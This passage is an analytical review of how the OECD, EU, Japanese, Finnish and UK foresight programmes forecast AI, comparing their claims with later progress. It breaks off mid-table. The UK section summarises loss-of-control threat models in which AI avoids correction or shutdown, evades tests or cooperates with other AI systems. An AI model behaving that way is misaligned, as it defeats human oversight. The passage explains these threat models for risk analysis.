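Ten months after publication, the lowest scenario, Progress Stalls, is out of date in mathematics. In it, the AI of 2030 manages some university-level mathematics but struggles with new problems. Hobbs and colleagues recorded a rise from 2 per cent in 2024 to 20 per cent in 2025 on FrontierMath, a test written by mathematicians. Models reached 94 per cent by September 2026, as Benjamin Todd noted in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In the Progress Slows scenario, AI reaches researcher-level reasoning in mathematics by 2030, but AI had already reached that level in 2026, when it produced proofs of famous problems.

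Software has at least kept up with the Progress Continues scenario. Two doublings in the 14 months after October 2025 would increase task length from 137 minutes to about nine hours, and AI now often completes day-long jobs, which are roughly that length or longer. The most important change, which concerns acceleration, is in how much AI research AI itself leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February, when the OECD published the scenarios.

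AI progress could still plateau. Hobbs and colleagues suggested that AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then stop, and progress in mathematics and programming is weak evidence of how AI will progress in robotics or social skills. But a government that gave the four scenarios equal weight in February should no longer do so.

### How member states affect the wording

The OECD works by consensus, and committees of national delegates approve many of its publications. Its Committee on Digital Economy Policy, for example, approved and declassified the OECD's classification framework for AI systems before publication (OECD, 2022). Hobbs and colleagues had more freedom because a working paper expresses only its authors' opinions, but they still thanked nine national delegations for their contributions. Three of these, Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia, are not OECD members and took part through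 the Global Partnership on AI, which has merged with the OECD's work. The nine do not include the United States, home of most of the leading AI companies.

Some of the wording seems to come from such a process. In 2021 the foresight staff wrote in their own voice that humanity could lose control, but by 2024 this had become the view of "some experts", balanced by the view of others. In 2026 the authors call the variants of the first three scenarios "potential" and AGI and superintelligence "speculative", although they then call all of them plausible. Four scenarios without probabilities are also easy for governments to accept, because no government has to endorse a forecast it dislikes.

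But the experts disagreed, and a careful author who didn't need a committee's approval might have hedged in the same places. The consensus procedure also did not keep AGI and superintelligence out of the 2026 paper. Consensus probably affected the tone of the OECD's work more than the range of possibilities it covered, which makes it harder for readers to tell which possibilities deserve the most attention.

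### The five questions before and after 2022

| Question | 2016–2021 | 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the authors name language models or generative AI? | No. The 2019 book mentions natural language processing | Yes, at length |
| Did they expect one system to do many tasks? | Only in descriptions of AGI | Yes, from the 2024 account of foundation models onwards |
| Did they give a date or a rate? | AGI "perhaps" this century in 2019, and general AI by 2035 in one scenario | Scores and doubling times for 2030, without probabilities |
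| Did they foresee the consequences? | Pressure on office jobs, disinformation and greater inequality | Fraud, cyberattacks and concentrated power, some of which had already begun |
| How did they treat AGI? | Set aside in 2019, a threat to humanity in 2021 | "Controversial" in 2024, plausible by 2030 in 2026 |

On the fourth question, the later work is not a clear improvement. Hobbs and colleagues wrote about what AI might be able to do and left its effects on jobs, public finances and security largely to others. In their box on superintelligence, they explain how it might arise but do not discuss whether people could control it, which was the main point of the 2021 box.

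The 2021 paper was wrong about who would hold the power. It warned that one actor "with relatively modest resources" could use self-improving AI to push civilisation towards collapse. So far, the most capable systems have come from a few companies with enormous resources, a situation better described by the OECD's 2024 warning about concentrated power. That danger calls for control over a handful of firms, whereas the earlier one calls for near-universal agreement among states.

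## European Union trend and risk reports

The European Union's main foresight series comes from the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), a network of officials from nine EU bodies, including the European Parliament, the European Commission and the European Investment Bank. ESPAS publishes a global trends report roughly every five years, around the time new leaders take over the EU institutions. The 2015, 2019 and 2024 editions, along with a short update in 2021, show how the EU's view of AI changed. The 2019 edition mentions superintelligence, two years before the OECD's foresight staff wrote about it.

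### Who does foresight in the EU

ESPAS began as a pilot project in the EU's 2010 budget, with four institutions taking part. *Global Trends to 2030* (2015) drew on four studies that ESPAS had commissioned from research institutes in 2012 and 2013, so some of the evidence was already two or three years old. The 2019 edition has a single author, Florence Gaub of the EU Institute for Security Studies, though the Parliament's research service contributed (Noonan, 2019). A team of six drafted the 2024 edition. The 2015 and 2024 editions state that they do not bind the institutions involved, which gave their authors some freedom.

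The Parliament's research service also published the *Global Trendometer*, a collection of essays on long-term trends. Gaub listed its July 2018 issue and the American *Paradox of Progress* among the works she built on, so the European series drew partly on the American one.

The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, co-authored the 2024 edition. Since 2020 the Commission has also published Strategic Foresight Reports, and in the same period it made one of its vice-presidents responsible for foresight. These reports have mainly covered resilience, strategic autonomy, the green and digital transitions and people's wellbeing, rather than AI.

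### Self-teaching drones by 2025

The 2015 edition sorts its claims by certainty into projections, uncertainties and wild cards. Its three technology wild cards are breakthroughs in extending human life, a major cyber-war, and a backlash against technology on ethical, religious or social grounds. The technology chapter does not mention a machine that could match human thinking, although the idea would have suited the wild card category well and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had made it widely known the year before.

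The chapter's AI forecasts are mainly about robots and vehicles. ESPAS predicted that robots, nanotechnology and AI would together replace people in repetitive production and even in household work. It wrote that "self-teaching algorithms" would allow vehicles, small drones and humanlike robots to operate on their own by around 2025. This was partly right. Driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities by 2025, but humanlike robots were still rare in homes and workplaces.

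ESPAS was more confident about connected devices, as American and OECD forecasters were. It expected more than 50 billion by 2020, but the 2024 edition puts the actual number for that year at 30.4 billion. The forecast was therefore more than 60 per cent too high, unless the two editions counted different things.

The 2015 report speculates freely in a page of invented news from 2030, which describes astronauts on Mars, a captured asteroid whose arrival four billion people watched, and the replacement of co-pilots in aeroplanes. The page also mentions "independent decision algorithms" as a new feature of irregular warfare, but it describes no machine that writes, translates or holds a conversation.

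### Superintelligence in half a sentence

*Global Trends to 2030* (Gaub, 2019) makes a much larger claim about AI, stating in large type that "Machine intelligence is beginning to rival human intelligence" and adding in the text that this will happen in the coming years. The reason it gives is expected innovation in AI, connected devices, advanced robotics, wearable electronics and 3D printing, which is odd because three of those five have little to do with whether a machine can think.

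Gaub expected AI to have modest effects on work. She thought machines would take over repetitive and mechanical tasks, with drivers, mail sorters and telephone operators among the worst affected, and that the change was "unlikely to be sudden or brutal, but incremental". If machines were about to rival human intelligence, they would probably take over other kinds of work too.

Two exhibits in the same edition were better warnings than the text. A table of studies on automation includes Frey and Osborne's well-known estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs were at risk, including most office and administrative support work. A chart from a 2015 World Economic Forum survey of more than 800 technology executives and experts shows the average year in which they expected various "tipping points". For AI and white-collar jobs, that year is 2025. This was a good date for officials to have in mind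 in 2019, but the chart does not explain what the tipping point would be, and it appears on a page about migration.

The edition ends with two short scenarios for 2030, depending on whether Europe acts. If it does, AI takes over repetitive jobs while people keep the main ones, and an international agreement leaves lethal decisions to humans. If it doesn't, "the unchecked evolution of superintelligence replaces human intelligence", robots kill indiscriminately, and big data undermines free will. Gaub did not define superintelligence or say how anyone might build it. She called the two scenarios extremes and expected the real future to lie between them.

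Even so, Gaub's sentence is striking for an EU document from April 2019, two months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. A year later, NATO's forecasters judged even human-level AI unlikely within twenty years. An official who took Gaub's sentence seriously would at least have asked for a briefing. But according to the technology section of the same edition, the loss of jobs to robots "does not mean" that robots will dominate humans, and after reading that, most officials would probably not have pursued the matter.

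The scenario also treats superintelligence as a result of weak regulation. In the version where Europe acts, the problem does not arise, although no measure in that version would prevent it. Elsewhere in the report, Gaub wrote that China and the United States were defining the future of technology. If so, a superintelligent system would most likely come from one of them, and European rules could do little to stop it.

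### The 2021 update

In *ESPAS Global Trends Mid-Term Report*, Gaub (2021) reviewed her own earlier work to see what had changed and what she had missed, which few foresight authors do. She admitted underestimating the danger of a pandemic and the potential for remote work. She cited research by J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to argue that regular reviews like this make foresight more accurate.

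She did not count AI among the things she had missed. She reported "major progress" in it, but her examples were modelling the pandemic, tracing infections and helping to diagnose the virus. The rest of the passage covers competition between the United States, China and Europe, the 60 countries that had national AI strategies by mid-2020, and the EU's ambition to set standards for the rest of the world.

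The update also lists weak signals, including laboratory-grown meat, glowing bacteria for street lighting, digital currencies, a computer chip in a pig's brain, and the Metaverse, Facebook's plan for a shared virtual world. Language models are not on the list. By then GPT-3 was almost 18 months old, and GitHub had been testing a coding assistant built on a related model since June.

The update appeared in November 2021, only weeks after Facebook presented its Metaverse plans, and uses sources from October, so production lag cannot explain why it left out language models. The OECD's scenarios of the same year also gave a large role to virtual worlds and none to language models. Facebook was promoting the Metaverse worldwide, while GPT-3 was known mainly to programmers and researchers, and both foresight teams seem to have followed the more widely publicized technology.

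### The "biggest disruptor"

*Global Trends to 2040* (Noonan, Drozd and colleagues, 2024) opens its technology chapter with the speed at which people adopt new inventions. Its main example is ChatGPT, which took two months to reach 100 million monthly users. The chapter presents ChatGPT as surprising for how quickly people adopted it, and includes little about what the system could do or why it was better than earlier ones.

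The report said that generative AI "could be the biggest disruptor since the EU was founded" because of its possible effects on education and skills, the economy and the welfare state. The think tank ICFG (2024) highlighted this sentence in its summary of the report. The comparison covers nearly seventy years, including the end of the Cold War, the introduction of the euro and the pandemic. None of the American, British or NATO reports published after ChatGPT's release made such a strong claim.

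The chapter on work includes a chart of job growth to 2030 that leaves out the disruption the technology chapter had called potentially the largest in the EU's history. The chart, taken from a 2019 European Commission study, shows employment growing mainly in occupations that need higher education and computing skills, "assuming no significant disruption by new technologies". Next to the chart, the chapter cites an estimate that 40 per cent of workers worldwide, and 60 per cent in advanced economies, are in jobs highly exposed to AI. An employment ministry that planned from the chart would have trained people for some of the jobs most exposed to language models.

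Noonan and colleagues suggested that generative AI could be "a peer in human collaboration" towards 2040. A box on "digital co-workers" describes how AI might join a team, share knowledge and help with decisions. It also covers whether people find such work satisfying, a question most foresight reports leave out. Early research suggested that people found a human colleague more motivating. The 2040 date looks too late, because AI agents were already doing day-long software jobs by 2026.

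In its only sentence on loss of control, the report calls AI "taking over" and causing real catastrophes an "extreme risk". It then turns to misuse by criminals and hostile states. It gives no probability or mechanism for loss of control, and neither the technology chapter nor the one on work mentions AGI. The British defence ministry's main AI section, published five months later, had even less on loss of control. But the report's sentence is as brief as Gaub's was in 2019, although heads of government had since discussed the subject at summits.

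### The five questions

| Question | 2015 | 2019 | 2021 update | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the authors name language models or generative AI? | No | No | No | Yes, with ChatGPT as the example |
| Did they expect one system to do many tasks? | No. They describe separate machines | Only by implication, in the line about rivalling human intelligence | No | Partly. Generative AI spreads across industries and joins teams |
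| Did they give a date or a rate? | Autonomous vehicles, drones and robots by about 2025 | White-collar jobs in 2025, in a borrowed chart | Only for jobs, by 2030 | A "peer" towards 2040 |
| Did they foresee the consequences? | Lost privacy, inequality and a squeezed middle class | Disinformation and job losses, mostly in routine work | Misuse of AI in conflict and a faster change in jobs | Pressure on schools, jobs and trust, some of which had begun |
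| How did they treat AGI? | Absent from the technology chapter | Superintelligence in the worse scenario | Not mentioned | AI "taking over" as an extreme risk |

The 2015 edition does better on the fourth question than its discussion of robots and drones would suggest. ESPAS expected "winner-takes-all" competition in digital markets and foresaw that some people would find it harder to tell reality from virtual reality. It also warned that the middle classes of rich countries might become poorer, whereas Gaub's 2019 text concentrated on drivers and mail sorters.

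### Whether regulation crowded out capability

EU institutions write laws for the single market, so their foresight staff ask what the EU should regulate. In 2019 Gaub listed the policy questions that new technology raised for Europe, including whether Europe wants to shape digital ethics, whether it is willing to invest and legislate, whether it should retrain workers, and whether it should oppose technologies that threaten democracy and human rights. The list does not include the question of what AI will be able to do by 2030, although the answers to several of the others depend on it.

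Across the EU's work, most of the space also goes to reasonable questions about Europe's position in technology and how it can benefit from AI. The Joint Research Centre's earlier report, *Artificial Intelligence*, briefly introduces the technology and then turns to Europe's position among the leading players. The 2024 technology chapter gives Europe's share of patents, research spending and "deep tech" funding (14 per cent, against more than 60 per cent for the United States), but no measure of AI's progress. The programme for ESPAS's 2025 conference, *Europe towards 2040*, includes a session on how the EU can get the best out of AI and quantum technology.

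The EU's concern with regulation cannot be the main reason its reports missed language models, because the National Intelligence Council and NATO do not regulate AI and missed them too. A report written from a European point of view can also examine capability. RAND (2025), working with the Centre for Future Generations, first asked how soon AGI might emerge and then whether Europe was ready for it.

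The EU's defenders can reply that it worried about the right things. Gaub warned in 2019 that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, and by 2026 the strongest models came from American companies and the best open-weight ones from China. The 2024 report predicted that private companies would own technologies as basic to modern life as roads or power lines, leaving governments dependent on them. Disinformation, surveillance and the handling of personal data were real problems before ChatGPT and became more pressing after it. A government that had prepared for all of these would have been better placed in 2023 than one that had predicted ChatGPT and done nothing else.

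This is a strong reply, but it treats capability and regulation as separate subjects. The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, sorted AI systems largely by intended use, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit. That works when each system has one purpose, but a language model has no fixed purpose, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose AI late in the process. Better foresight about capability would have helped them write those rules from the start.

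Gaub wrote that foresight does not have to be accurate, and that the 2019 edition would succeed or fail by "the extent of the action it generated". The EU legislated on AI earlier than most governments, which counts in the series' favour by that test, although it is hard to show that the reports had much influence. But accuracy also affects which action a government takes. Someone using the 2019 edition to draft a law would have found good reasons to regulate AI, but would have read mostly about robots and routine work.

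## Dated and ranked technology forecasts in Japan and Finland

A forecast that gives a year or a rank can be checked against a definite claim. Japan's government asks thousands of experts when each of several hundred technologies will arrive, and Finland's parliament has published lists of a hundred technologies scored by how promising they are. Surveys of AI researchers and forecasting tournaments also produce dates, but the Japanese and Finnish exercises cover every field of technology, so AI is only one of many subjects, alongside batteries, drugs and DNA sequencing.

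### Two dates for every topic

Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), part of the science ministry, has run a Delphi survey roughly every five years since 1971. The foresight researcher Cuhls (2016) writes that the Delphi method was originally used to assess science and technology, especially when developments would arrive. Committees of specialists choose the topics, and experts then answer the same questions in two rounds.

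In its tenth survey, published in 2015, NISTEP asked 4,309 respondents about 932 topics. They rated each topic's importance from 1 (very low) to 4 (very high), along with its uncertainty, its ethical difficulty and Japan's competitiveness in it. They also rated "discontinuity", which NISTEP defined as research results that disrupt a market instead of extending the present.

The survey then asked about timing in two ways. "Technical realisation" means that someone somewhere in the world has made the technology work. Respondents could answer that this had already happened, would happen or would not happen, or that they didn't know. Those who expected it gave a year between 2015 and 2050. "Social implementation" means that people in Japan are using the technology.

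The two dates distinguish surprise about when a technology works from surprise about when people adopt it. None of the American, British or European reports makes this distinction. If experts expect a technology to work in 2020 and to reach Japanese society in 2027, a ministry has seven years to prepare after the first demonstration. With ChatGPT there was almost no such interval, because anyone with a web browser could use it on the day OpenAI released it.

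Repeating the questions also changes the forecast dates. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that opinions converged in the second round and that forecasts for about 20 per cent of topics moved later by two or three years. This finding covers all fields, so it doesn't show that the experts became too cautious about AI in particular. But if a few specialists had expected an early breakthrough in AI, their view would have been the most useful in the survey, and seeing the group's answer would have encouraged them to abandon it.

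### From the 2015 survey to the 2024 survey

NISTEP's *S&T Foresight 2019* (2019) cut the list to 702 topics and linked them to 50 visions of Japanese society. Its target year was 2040, though the survey looked as far as 2050. About 5,300 experts took part, according to NISTEP's overview of the eleventh survey. The institute used natural language processing and other AI techniques to collect and analyse material. It published the detailed Delphi volume in June 2020, a month after OpenAI described GPT-3.

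The next survey opened on 20 June 2024. According to NISTEP's invitation to the twelfth survey (2024), it covers about 836 topics with a horizon of 2055, and respondents say what Japan should do first to bring each topic about. AI now appears in the name of one of the eight fields, "AI, ICT, analytics and services", whereas the equivalent field in 2015 was "ICT and analytics".

GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. A Japanese official who wanted the experts' forecast dates in the spring of 2023 would have had to use answers from 2019. A five-year survey cycle suits nuclear fusion or earthquake engineering but is too slow for a field whose leading models change several times a year.

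### How many Japanese forecasts came true

NISTEP also goes back to its old topics, which few foresight offices do. It has assessed them in every survey since 1992, according to Kishimoto, Yokoo and Tomizawa (2015). The Institute for Future Engineering (2011), in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, reported results for the first five surveys, which date from 1970 to 1991. These are the assessments made about twenty years after each survey, with the last column added here:

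| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Fully or partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 28% | 36% | 36% | 64% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% | 84% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% | 71% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% | 71% |
| Fifth | 10% | 58% | 32% | 68% |

About 70 per cent of the topics count as successes if partial realisation is enough, but only 10 to 28 per cent were fully realised. Including partly realised topics also reverses the order of the surveys, since the first has the highest rate of fully realised topics but the lowest combined rate. Most of the apparent accuracy therefore depends on the "partly realised" category, which assessors can apply to anything that works in part.

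The assessors also counted a topic as a success if it had come about by the time of the check, even if it missed the year the experts gave. A technology predicted for 1980 that arrived in 1989 would still count. For a government preparing for AI, a nine-year error could matter more than whether the technology arrived at all.

The check was not entirely independent either, because the Institute for Future Engineering has close ties to the exercise and ran the twelfth survey as a contractor (NISTEP, 2024).

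### Finland's hundred technologies

The Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future has studied the social effects of new technology since the 1990s. In 2013 it published a list of a hundred "radical technological solutions". *100 opportunities for Finland and the world* (2015) presents the list in English with updated descriptions. Linturi, Kuusi and Ahlqvist, who wrote it, found candidates partly through a Facebook group of about 600 people, who suggested news of breakthroughs.

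Each technology received 25 scores. Twenty measured its impact on different areas of life, such as passenger traffic, learning, health care and democracy, using the values 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20. The other five covered maturity between 2020 and 2030 (1 to 4), scientific promise (0 to 2), commercial research (0 or 1), Finnish expertise (0 or 1) and Finland's access to the market (0 to 3). In slightly simplified form, the calculation was:

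score = (sum of the 20 impacts) × (sum of the other 5 scores)

Suppose one technology has an impact of 20 in each of ten areas but is immature and has no Finnish industry behind it. Its impacts add up to 200. If its other scores are 1, 2, 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 4, its total is 200 × 4 = 800. A second technology has an impact of only 5 in each of all twenty areas, but is mature and suits Finnish exporters. If its other scores are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 2, its total is 100 × 9 = 900, so it ranks higher with half the impact. Linturi and colleagues also published a global ranking that left out the two Finnish scores, which are the last two in each list here. The first technology would rank higher there, with 800 points to 600.

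The formula was sensible for a country choosing where to invest, but it worked against distant technologies with very large potential effects. So did the entry rule, which required a technology to be available by 2020. None of the hundred titles refers to general AI or to software that writes.

The impact scores were also less exact than they look. Scoring a hundred technologies in each of twenty areas required 2,000 judgements, which Linturi and colleagues described as the "ad hoc judgments of four evaluators".

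### Language in 29th place

These are the entries closest to language and reasoning, with what one of the list's authors recommended when he reviewed it in 2016:

| Entry in the 2013 list | Global rank | Rank for Finland | Recommendation in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern recognition and search | 25 | 27 | Keep |
| Speech recognition and translation | 29 | 34 | Keep, and add speech synthesis |
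| Robots that recognise and manage emotions | 36 | 42 | Keep or merge |
| Simulation and mapping of the brain | 46 | 48 | Split between other entries |
| Predictive analytics from self-organising data | 66 | 67 | Remove |

Translation ranked below gamification (the use of game techniques in work and teaching), which was sixth in the world and fourth for Finland. Self-driving cars were tenth in the world and seventh for Finland. A reader could reasonably have concluded that Finland should prepare for robots and gamification before machines that handle language.

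The top of the global ranking looks much better in hindsight. Extremely dense processors came first, and open data and big data second. Computing power and data are two of the three inputs to scaling, and Linturi and colleagues listed language translation among the uses of big data. They ranked these inputs correctly but did not consider that combining them might produce a machine that could write, answer questions and program.

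### The 2016 review and the "verbot"

The committee didn't wait long to check its list. Linturi (2016), in *Technological change 2013–2016*, used more than a thousand news links from 132 members of the Facebook group, which had grown to 1,660 people. He scored how fast each technology had progressed and averaged the results by rank:

| Rank in the 2013 list | Average rate of progress |
|---|---|
| 1–25 | 3.64 |
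| 26–50 | 3.36 |
| 51–75 | 3.00 |
| 76–100 | 2.76 |

The order is right, and Linturi called it a remarkable success. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because he had helped write the original list, moderated the Facebook group and assigned the new scores. He also acknowledged that the ranking method partly produced the result, since it already gave higher scores for maturity and investment. "Progress" could also mean little more than activity. Vactrains, which would run through tubes at about 1,200 kilometres an hour, were among the technologies rated as advancing quickly because somebody was building a test track in California.

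The review's new entries are more impressive than its scores. Linturi proposed about fifteen, including indoor farming, small fuel cells and blockchain. One was "Verbot – communicative and literary robots", which covered machines that could hold a conversation, edit news and write articles. His examples of Verbot included Amazon's Echo speaker, a program that wrote stories for the *Los Angeles Times* and a Microsoft chatbot in China.

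The Finnish entry came before the transformer, and four years before NATO's card on machine-written reports and posts. It doesn't describe a language model, since the news-writing programs of the time mostly filled in templates. But a school or newspaper that had followed the subject from 2016 would have been better prepared for ChatGPT.

Another proposed entry was "Artificial general intelligence". Linturi gave no definition or date, and most of his examples were separate systems that played poker, solved a scientific problem or recognised what was happening in a photograph. He thought the most important development was AI platforms, which would allow new uses to spread quickly. The links below the entry include an open letter on the risks of AI, an article about Google DeepMind's hopes for a computer that programs itself, and one about the founding of OpenAI. Finland's parliament therefore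 had a link about OpenAI in its files, among a thousand others, almost seven years before the company released ChatGPT.

### Forecasts for 2030 that arrived early

The descriptions in the 2013 list often cover what might be possible in 2030. Readers can use Linturi's review to compare some of them with what existed by early 2016.

| Expected for 2030 | Nearest result by early 2016 |
|---|---|
| People chat online, each in their own language | Skype's test version interpreted between four languages, and Microsoft translated text between 50 |
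| Phones that identify a person from a photograph "might be common" | Facebook and other applications identified people from photographs, even from a new angle |
| A digital assistant has its user's own face and voice | Software put a speech by George W. Bush on the faces of other public figures |
| A household robot learns by imitating its owner | A research robot imitated television cooks |

Most of these results were narrower than the forecast, but they came about fourteen years before the forecast date. This error in timing would have been hard to see if Linturi and colleagues had written only that translation "will improve", without giving a date.

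How late the forecasts were depends on what counts as fulfilling them. For example, in the first forecast in the table, Linturi and colleagues wrote that by 2030 "it is possible that" people will chat online in their mother tongues, provided that these are among the main languages. The sentence does not specify speech or text, how good the translation must be, or how many people must be able to use it.

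If it is enough for two people to copy typed messages into a translation program, the 2030 forecast had come true before the English edition appeared and was at least 16 years too late. The same entry reports that such programs already gave "rather comprehensible" results. If the chat service itself must translate while people speak, Skype's test version met the condition by early 2016, about 14 years before the forecast date. If the condition is a free tool that handles slang, jokes and context in most major languages, ChatGPT is a reasonable candidate, which would put the date at November 2022 and the error at about eight years. If the translation must be as reliable as a professional interpreter in a hospital or a court, one could still argue that 2030 was about right.

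People who agree about what the software can do can therefore judge the same sentence to be 16 years wrong or perfectly accurate. The words "it is possible that" make the forecast even harder to assess, because it could be defended as correct even if nobody could chat this way in 2030.

NISTEP's separate dates for technical realisation and social implementation would remove part of the confusion. Skype's test could count as technical realisation, while social implementation would come only when ordinary people in Japan used such a service. Assessors would still have to decide how good the translation must be. A better topic would set that standard in advance, for example: "A free service lets a Finnish and a Japanese speaker talk for ten minutes, and bilingual judges find no serious misunderstanding in nine conversations out of ten." Writing 700 topics this way would be tedious for most experts,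 but it would be worth doing for the twenty or so that matter most.

### The later Finnish lists

*Societal transformation 2018–2037* (Linturi and Kuusi, 2019) contains a second full list, first published in Finnish in 2018. Linturi and Kuusi added a hundred aims for legislation and two hundred possible new professions, which made the list more useful to a parliament. According to the parliament's summary in the Global Trends and Future Scenarios Index, *Societal Transformations 2018 to 2037*, they expected several of the technologies to each affect organisations and daily life more by 2037 than the internet and smartphones had. That was a bold claim for 2018, and it looks reasonable for AI.

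The ranks in the two lists are not comparable. Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues (2022), in *Radical Technology Inquirer*, explain that the second version defined its technologies more systematically and used a completely new method of evaluation. If an AI entry rose thirty places, nobody could tell how much was due to progress in AI and how much to the new method. NISTEP's surveys have a milder version of this problem because its committees draw up a new set of topics for each one.

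The same article makes a good argument against forecasting a technology with the usual adoption curves, which assume that an invention hardly changes while it spreads. Language models changed a great deal, and ChatGPT's users had access to GPT-4 within four months of the chatbot's release.

For the 2026 edition, the committee used generative AI in the research. *Societal transformations 2026* (Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues, 2026) covers the period to 2045 and adds more than 2,000 pages of appendices, designed mainly for AI systems to read. Readers can ask questions about the material through a customised version of ChatGPT. Björkroth and colleagues warn that the quality of the answers varies with the model, even when the data and instructions are identical. This variation makes it harder to check later what the forecast was.

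### The five questions

A Delphi survey is a collection of separate judgements, so the Japanese column describes how the questionnaire deals with each question.

| Question | Japan's questionnaire | Finland, 2013 | Finland, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the authors name language models or generative AI? | Only if a committee proposes such a topic | No. Translation is the closest entry | Nearly. "Verbots" converse and write articles |
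| Did they expect one system to do many tasks? | Experts judge each topic separately | No. Speech, faces and emotions are separate | Partly, through shared AI platforms |
| Did they give a date or a rate? | Two dates for each topic | Mostly 2030, with some growth rates | No dates for verbots or AGI |
| Did they foresee the consequences? | Ratings of importance and ethical difficulty | Impact scores for twenty areas of life | Large effects on jobs and society, with little detail |
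| How did they treat AGI? | Like any other topic, with "will not happen" as a possible answer | No entry | An entry without a definition |

Both formats handle the second question badly because they divide technology into 100 or 702 items and score each one separately. ChatGPT would have fallen under several items at once, and no single item's score would have shown how much had changed. Combining the items does not help much, because experts who expect translation in one year and programming in another have not said whether the same machine will do both.

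Among the government reports, only Japan's use a format that can record how many experts think AGI will never happen, alongside the dates given by those who think it will. A minister could learn more from that split than from a sentence calling AGI "controversial", especially if the share of sceptics fell sharply from one survey to the next.

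## UK government scenarios for AI in 2030

Unlike the Japanese and Finnish forecasters, Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) started from AI systems that can each do many tasks. It wrote five scenarios in 2023 about "frontier AI", the government's term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and five new scenarios in 2026. The OECD's trajectories for 2030 mainly concern AI's capabilities, but GO-Science also varied who controls AI, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. Its scenarios are therefore the clearest example of government foresight devoted to advanced AI since ChatGPT's release.

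### Five scenarios for the Bletchley summit

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote the first set of scenarios quickly, for the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. Its *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023) came out the month before, with short versions of the scenarios. The full versions are in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025), which is dated January 2024 but was not published until April 2025, even though GO-Science expected the scenarios to become outdated quickly.

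More than 70 experts contributed. The team grouped 27 uncertainties about AI into five "critical uncertainties": capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. Each had a high and a low extreme, giving 32 possible combinations. The team checked every extreme against every other and discarded combinations that made little sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five that seemed most diverse and interesting, so a scenario's selection is not evidence that it is likely. Because capability was one of the critical uncertainties, every scenario had to specify how capable AI would be, unlike the defence ministry's four worlds of 2018.

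The office scored each scenario from 1 to 5. High scores mean more capable, more open, safer and more widely used AI, and closer cooperation between countries.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source developers release autonomous agents that cause accidents and help criminals | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
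| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Specialised systems from big companies replace workers | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Many suppliers sell moderately capable AI, and fraud spreads | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | A company launches an apparent AGI that nobody can fully test | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | Errors persist and investors lose interest | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

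The scenarios leave out action by the British government so that officials can add their own policies and see what changes. None describes a largely favourable future, because most of the office's experts thought a good outcome would require government action. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" has the highest safety score, but unemployment and poverty rise in it. This was a useful warning for a summit on safety, because AI can still do a lot of harm when it does what its owners want.

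The Government Office for Science added ten wild cards, which it considered possible but not likely by 2030. One was superintelligence, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself until it exceeds all humans at all tasks.

### AGI, autonomy and loss of control in 2023

The paper on future risks discussed AGI in far more detail than either the defence ministry or the US National Intelligence Council had. The Government Office for Science consulted experts whose estimates for the first AGI ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. Several people at leading laboratories thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years (2028 to 2033). Respondents to earlier surveys had given dates between 2040 and 2068 for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI.

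The office was right to warn that many people who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in saying so, because a reputation for powerful models attracts investment. But the same paper noted that lab staff might know more than outsiders about what their next models could do. After the progress of 2026, lab staff's dates for AGI look more plausible than those from the surveys.

Experts also disagreed about whether existing designs could lead to AGI. Some believed that more computing power, data and money would be enough, while others thought that AI needed new designs to keep improving at the same pace. The office listed four things that could make the existing approach falter, each of which an official could check every year: a shortage of computing power, an end to the gains from scale, a shortage of good training data, and weak demand.

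AI systems were still poor at working autonomously in 2023. AutoGPT, a program that let GPT-4 set its own sub-tasks, often got stuck in a loop, and the office could not confirm claims that AutoGPT had built an app. The office thought truly autonomous agents would need better memory, planning and self-correction.

On existential risk, the Government Office for Science concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" a threat from future AI, though many experts thought it highly unlikely. An AI system would first have to gain some control over something important, such as weapons or financial systems, and then use it while defeating people's attempts to intervene. The office described three ways this might happen:

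- A self-improving system pursues its goal in a way that harms people, and avoids correction or being switched off.
- One company gets so far ahead that its model underlies many key systems, which then fail in unexpected ways.
- People gradually hand over critical systems until they depend on machines that they do not understand.

"Insufficient evidence to rule out" is a weak claim that could justify spending almost any amount on the problem. The paper was more useful in listing the abilities that would increase the danger: acting independently, evading shutdown, cooperating with other AI systems, telling a test from real use, and improving itself. Global Trends, published two years earlier, had no such list.

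The office also advised, rightly in hindsight, against concentrating on AGI, because a model that far surpasses people at some tasks could be dangerous even if it lags behind them at others.

### The 2026 set

The UK Government published the new scenarios in June 2026. GO-Science developed them with the technology department and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Thirteen government bodies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, joined the workshops. The outside advisers and reviewers included Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Hamish Hobbs, who led the OECD's work on trajectories. The UK Government and the OECD both describe AI progress that slows, continues or accelerates, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the people involved overlap.

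The method was unchanged, except that job displacement became a separate, sixth uncertainty. A high displacement score means that AI mainly replaces workers instead of helping them.

| Scenario | AI compared with people | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
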